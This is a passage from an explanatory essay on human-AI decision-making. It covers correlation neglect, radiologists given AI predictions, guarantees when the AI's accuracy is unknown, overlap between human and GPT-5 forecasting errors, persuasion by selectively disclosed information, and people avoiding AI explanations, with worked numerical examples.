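The search results in the Google DeepMind experiment were just as relevant after people had practised, but they no longer raised accuracy. An ideal agent can always ignore an extra signal, but people can do worse with one, even when it is accurate and contains something they don't know.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses an example to show that two weak signals can be very informative together. In the example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI does equally well. A flag from either one alone raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

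Now suppose the AI has only the X-ray the doctor has already read, and it flags exactly the same patients as the doctor does. Its flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1% and may start a treatment that more than nine in ten of these patients don't need.

Economists call it correlation neglect when a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know and so counts the shared evidence twice.

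Counting the same evidence twice can turn useful advice into harmful advice. The neighbour with the barometer averages −12 points a day by leaving the umbrella at home when the pressure is low and the chance of rain is 29%. The forecast on those days is "rain", but it comes from the same barometer. If the neighbour counts it as new evidence, their estimated odds of rain rise fourfold, from 4:10 to 16:10, or a 62% chance. The neighbour then takes the umbrella and averages −13.

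### How much overlap is too much?

The *Bayesian Framework* paper works out when double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. In its model, the state is a number, such as the price of a house, and many small cues each give a noisy reading of it. The person and the AI each average the cues they have seen. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person has also seen.

The quality of each signal is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. Write τ₀ for the precision of the prior, τ_H for the person's signal and τ_A for the AI's. The person knows all three and weights each source by its precision, which would be ideal if there were no overlap. Their expected squared error is then

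1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is what the error would be without any overlap, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two gives the condition for advice to help. If the person already has no more than half of the AI's cues, the advice always reduces their error. If they have more than half, it does so only when

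τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

In a small example, the prior has a precision of 1 and the person has six cues with a combined precision of 1. The table shows the expected squared error with three AIs of increasing quality. The person already has two thirds of each AI's cues.

| AI's cues | Of these, already seen by the person | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Ideal agent with both signals |
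|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

The weakest AI increases the person's error. It has one cue that the person lacks, which could reduce their error by 0.017, but double counting the two cues they share adds 0.024. With the second AI, the new information outweighs the double counting, and the person with the AI's help does better than either would alone. The third AI already has all of the person's cues, so the person only adds noise.

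If an AI improves by collecting more cues at random from the same pool, such as text on the web, the share of its cues that people already have stays about the same. The paper concludes that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people keep double counting. This conclusion also requires the AI to keep finding new cues. If it could never get more than the six cues in the second row, the person with the AI would remain the best combination.

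The paper suggests three remedies but tests none of them. Developers could train an AI to predict what people miss, which is the aim of ComplLLM. Designers could separate new information from shared information on the screen, and people could learn to recognize the overlap.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed them chest X-rays from 324 past patients and asked how likely each of several conditions was. For each case, radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

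The researchers told participants that the AI had only the X-ray, and showed them 50 examples of its predictions. They scored everyone against answers from five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88.

Participants' estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history reduced their error by 4.0%. The five experts who set the standard for accuracy also had the history, which may have brought participants who saw it closer to the experts' answers.

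The average for the AI combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Its predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. They also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been uncertain, but reduced it for those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

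log of the final odds = b × weight of the AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

For an ideal agent, b and d are both 1, and the weight of the AI's evidence depends on what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, and versions of the model without this mistake fitted the data much worse.

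Giving the AI too little weight doesn't cancel out the double counting, because correlation neglect can move a belief in the wrong direction, and a smaller weight only makes that move smaller. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that for one patient a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of it and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, and a radiologist with the estimated weights would raise the estimate to 67%. But suppose that, among patients to whom the radiologist gives 60%, the AI gives 50% to most who have the condition and 30% to most who don't. The AI's prediction is then evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

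To check this, Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by how a radiologist who neglects the overlap would revise an estimate, compared with an ideal agent. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

| Expected revision, compared with the ideal one | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | +0.032 |
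| Wrong direction | +0.042 |

If the radiologists had only given the AI too little weight, its predictions should have helped in all three groups.

These are averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and a stronger one would change the size of these effects and perhaps whether assistance helps at all, as in the table of cues.

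The researchers propose dividing the work. They calculated that either a radiologist or the AI should handle most patients alone, depending on the AI's prediction, and that radiologists should rarely use AI assistance. If radiologists combined the information correctly, assisted reading would be the best choice for many more patients. These calculations use the experiment's data, and the researchers have not tried the system in a hospital. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also call for separate roles. Jain and colleagues did test such a division for fact-checking, and it worked.

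Feedback on accuracy could also correct people's tendency to give an AI too little weight. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer from 75 scans each, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. Before a second round, they received figures on their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. Such figures don't show which of the AI's evidence a radiologist has already used, so they are less suited to correcting double counting.

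### Advice of unknown quality

The radiologists had at least seen how the AI compared with other doctors, but people often use an AI for a task on which nobody has measured its accuracy. For example, a scientist can get a language model's predictions for 100 experiments in a few minutes, but can check them only by running the experiments.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in this position can be certain of gaining from the AI. They assume that the person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how closely the AI's answers track those estimates, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's answers track the truth. The person wants a rule that reduces their expected squared error for every level of AI quality they consider possible.

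Write ω for the state, H for the person's estimate and A for the AI's signal. Let δ be the smallest possible covariance between A and ω, where covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Adding some positive fraction of the AI's signal to the person's own estimate is certain to help only if

γ < δ × Var(H | ω) / Var(H)

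The ratio on the right is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If errors overlap, the AI therefore has to be good or the person has to be poor. The largest reduction in squared error that such a rule can guarantee is

(δ × Var(H | ω) / Var(H) − γ)² / Var(A)

Suppose the state has a variance of 1. The person's estimate has a variance of 0.5, or 0.25 once the state is known, so half of its variation is noise. The AI's signal has a variance of 1 and a covariance with the state of at least 0.4. The error covariance must then be below 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error is 0.5.

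| Largest error covariance | Fraction of the AI's signal to add | Guaranteed reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A person who also gave slightly less weight to their own estimate could guarantee a little more, about 0.043 in the first row.

Under Byun and Wilder's assumptions, the condition is equivalent to a simpler requirement that the AI's minimum covariance with the state exceed its covariance with the person's own estimate. The second covariance is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three rows, and the person can measure it without learning any true outcomes. In the last row, the AI may be no more closely related to the truth than to the person's opinion, and its advice could just repeat that opinion.

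An ideal agent already knows how good the AI is. For everyone else, an obvious remedy is to learn more about its accuracy. If past results raised the known minimum in the last row from 0.4 to 0.5, the person could guarantee a reduction of 0.01. Lai and Tan provided this kind of information by stating their AI's accuracy.

Certainty is also a strict standard. Someone willing to risk doing worse for a good chance of improving could use the AI more freely than these rules allow.

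### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared human and AI errors on two collections of predictions. The first contained 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The second covered 43 social science survey experiments, for which people had predicted the size of the effects. GPT-5 made the AI forecasts for the first collection and GPT-5-mini made them for the second. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may make different errors.

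The AI's errors were positively correlated with people's, with correlations of 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments. The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors differ from people's. In some prompts they asked the model to predict and correct human errors, in others to reason differently from people or from its own first attempt, and in one to disregard background information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset.

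The successful prompt asked GPT-5-mini for an unreasonable prediction, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, this changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own predictions became less accurate, but combining them with people's predictions reduced the error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary prompt. They helped more because they differed more from what people already thought, but with only 43 experiments, the difference could be due to chance.

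The ForecastBench figures call for more caution. Answering 50% to every question would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, yet the human forecasters scored 0.514 and GPT-5 scored 0.451. When Byun and Wilder asked GPT-5 for unreasonable forecasts, its error fell to 0.216. Errors so much larger than those from a constant guess suggest a problem in how the data matched forecasts with outcomes, which would give people and the AI the same errors.

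A high correlation can also arise without any shared information. The prompts define an error as the outcome minus the forecast, so two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, since both are off by the same amount on every question. The theory's condition concerns errors that remain related once the outcome is held fixed. The correlation of 0.96 may therefore greatly overstate the overlap relevant to that condition.

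Measuring the relationship once and reusing it may not work either. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining the two predictions on other topics, then applied it to survey experiments about attitudes to immigration. Its error was about six times that of a rule fitted to immigration itself. For several other topics, using a rule fitted to different topics made almost no difference.

Byun and Wilder tested only prompting as a remedy. They propose that developers train models to give complementary information from the start. ComplLLM trains for this, but its reward depends on past cases with known outcomes, which a person in this situation lacks.

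### When the party choosing the information has other aims

In the cases so far, whoever supplied the information wanted the person to decide well. A lender, a seller or an AI company may instead want the person to make a particular decision. Economists who study information design ask what such a party would choose to reveal.

Suppose an umbrella seller has a perfect forecast and decides in advance on which days to announce "rain". The seller announces it on all 30 wet days and on 60 of the 70 dry ones. An ideal agent who knows this policy puts the chance of rain after an announcement at 30 in 90, or one third. At that probability, taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally good. If the agent takes it after every announcement, the seller has changed the decision on 90 days out of 100. The agent's average payoff is still −30, the same as with no information, although seeing the forecast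 itself would be worth 30 points a day.

An ideal agent who knows the seller's policy can't end up below −30, but someone who neglects correlations can. Suppose the seller sends the same announcement through two channels that look independent, and now makes it on 64 dry days. The true chance of rain after an announcement is 32%, so the person should leave the umbrella at home. Counting the announcement twice raises their estimate to 34%, so they take the umbrella and average −32. According to the *Bayesian Framework* paper, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin showed in 2022 that a persuader can fully exploit correlation neglect to manipulate beliefs.

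Measures such as ACIV assume an ideal agent who knows how the information it sees was selected, but most people don't know this. If a lender shows an applicant only the facts that favour an expensive loan, the ideal agent would discount them, while an applicant who doesn't know about the selection may take them as a fair sample.

Selecting which analyses people see can steer them, as it did when Li, Zhu and colleagues' system chose among GPT-4's analyses. Showing people all the analyses may be a remedy, since on the income task people who saw them all were not significantly less accurate than people who saw a selection. But the experiment tested this only with a system designed to make people more accurate. Showing everything may not protect people from a party with other aims, since that party may also write the analyses.

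### Explanations that people undervalue or avoid

An explanation can also fail to help because people choose not to look at it. Alex Chan's registered trial, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), with 1,000 planned participants, is designed to measure how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants predict whether a borrower repaid a loan that an AI labelled high risk. They can bid for an explanation that gives the main reason for the label, such as a two-year gap in the borrower's employment.

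After their first bid, participants receive a private note revealing that the borrower spent the two-year gap on an accredited training course. The borrower had not lost a job, although the AI's training data would suggest otherwise. The note should make the explanation more valuable, because the label is probably wrong if the gap caused it but still informative if something else did.

As an invented example, suppose that before the note arrives, the label is right 70% of the time whatever caused it, so the explanation adds nothing to the prediction. After the note arrives, the chance that the borrower repaid is 80% if the gap caused the label and 30% otherwise. If the two causes are equally likely, a person can then be right at most 55% of the time without the explanation and 75% of the time with it.

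The registry entry has no results, but Chan has reported an experiment with this design elsewhere. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they received the note. Bids rose only among participants whom the researchers had guided through the reasoning, and the increase there was 23.7%. Chan (2026) concludes in *Preference for Explainable AI* that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and improved their decisions.

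This makes guidance a tested remedy, at least for what people are willing to pay. All participants bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall in bids may come from being asked twice. Comparing the guided and unguided groups avoids that problem. But the guidance walked participants through the same kind of case they then faced, and it may have hinted that a higher bid was right. People who learned the logic this way might still miss it in a case that looks different.

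In Chan's main experiment, people avoided explanations for a different reason. Participants allocated a real $10,000 loan between two borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the predictions and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race or gender. Participants who learned that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers were more likely to overrule it.

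The gap in avoidance between the two groups almost vanished when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. This result supports Chan's interpretation that people were avoiding an uncomfortable fact, but replacing the details is a poor remedy because it removes the information that mattered. The institute's article proposes changing people's incentives instead. The experiment partly supports this, because participants whose pay did not depend on repayment avoided explanations less. But a lender that paid its staff this way would also give them less reason to predict repayment well, and participants without that incentive were less likely to look at the AI's predictions.
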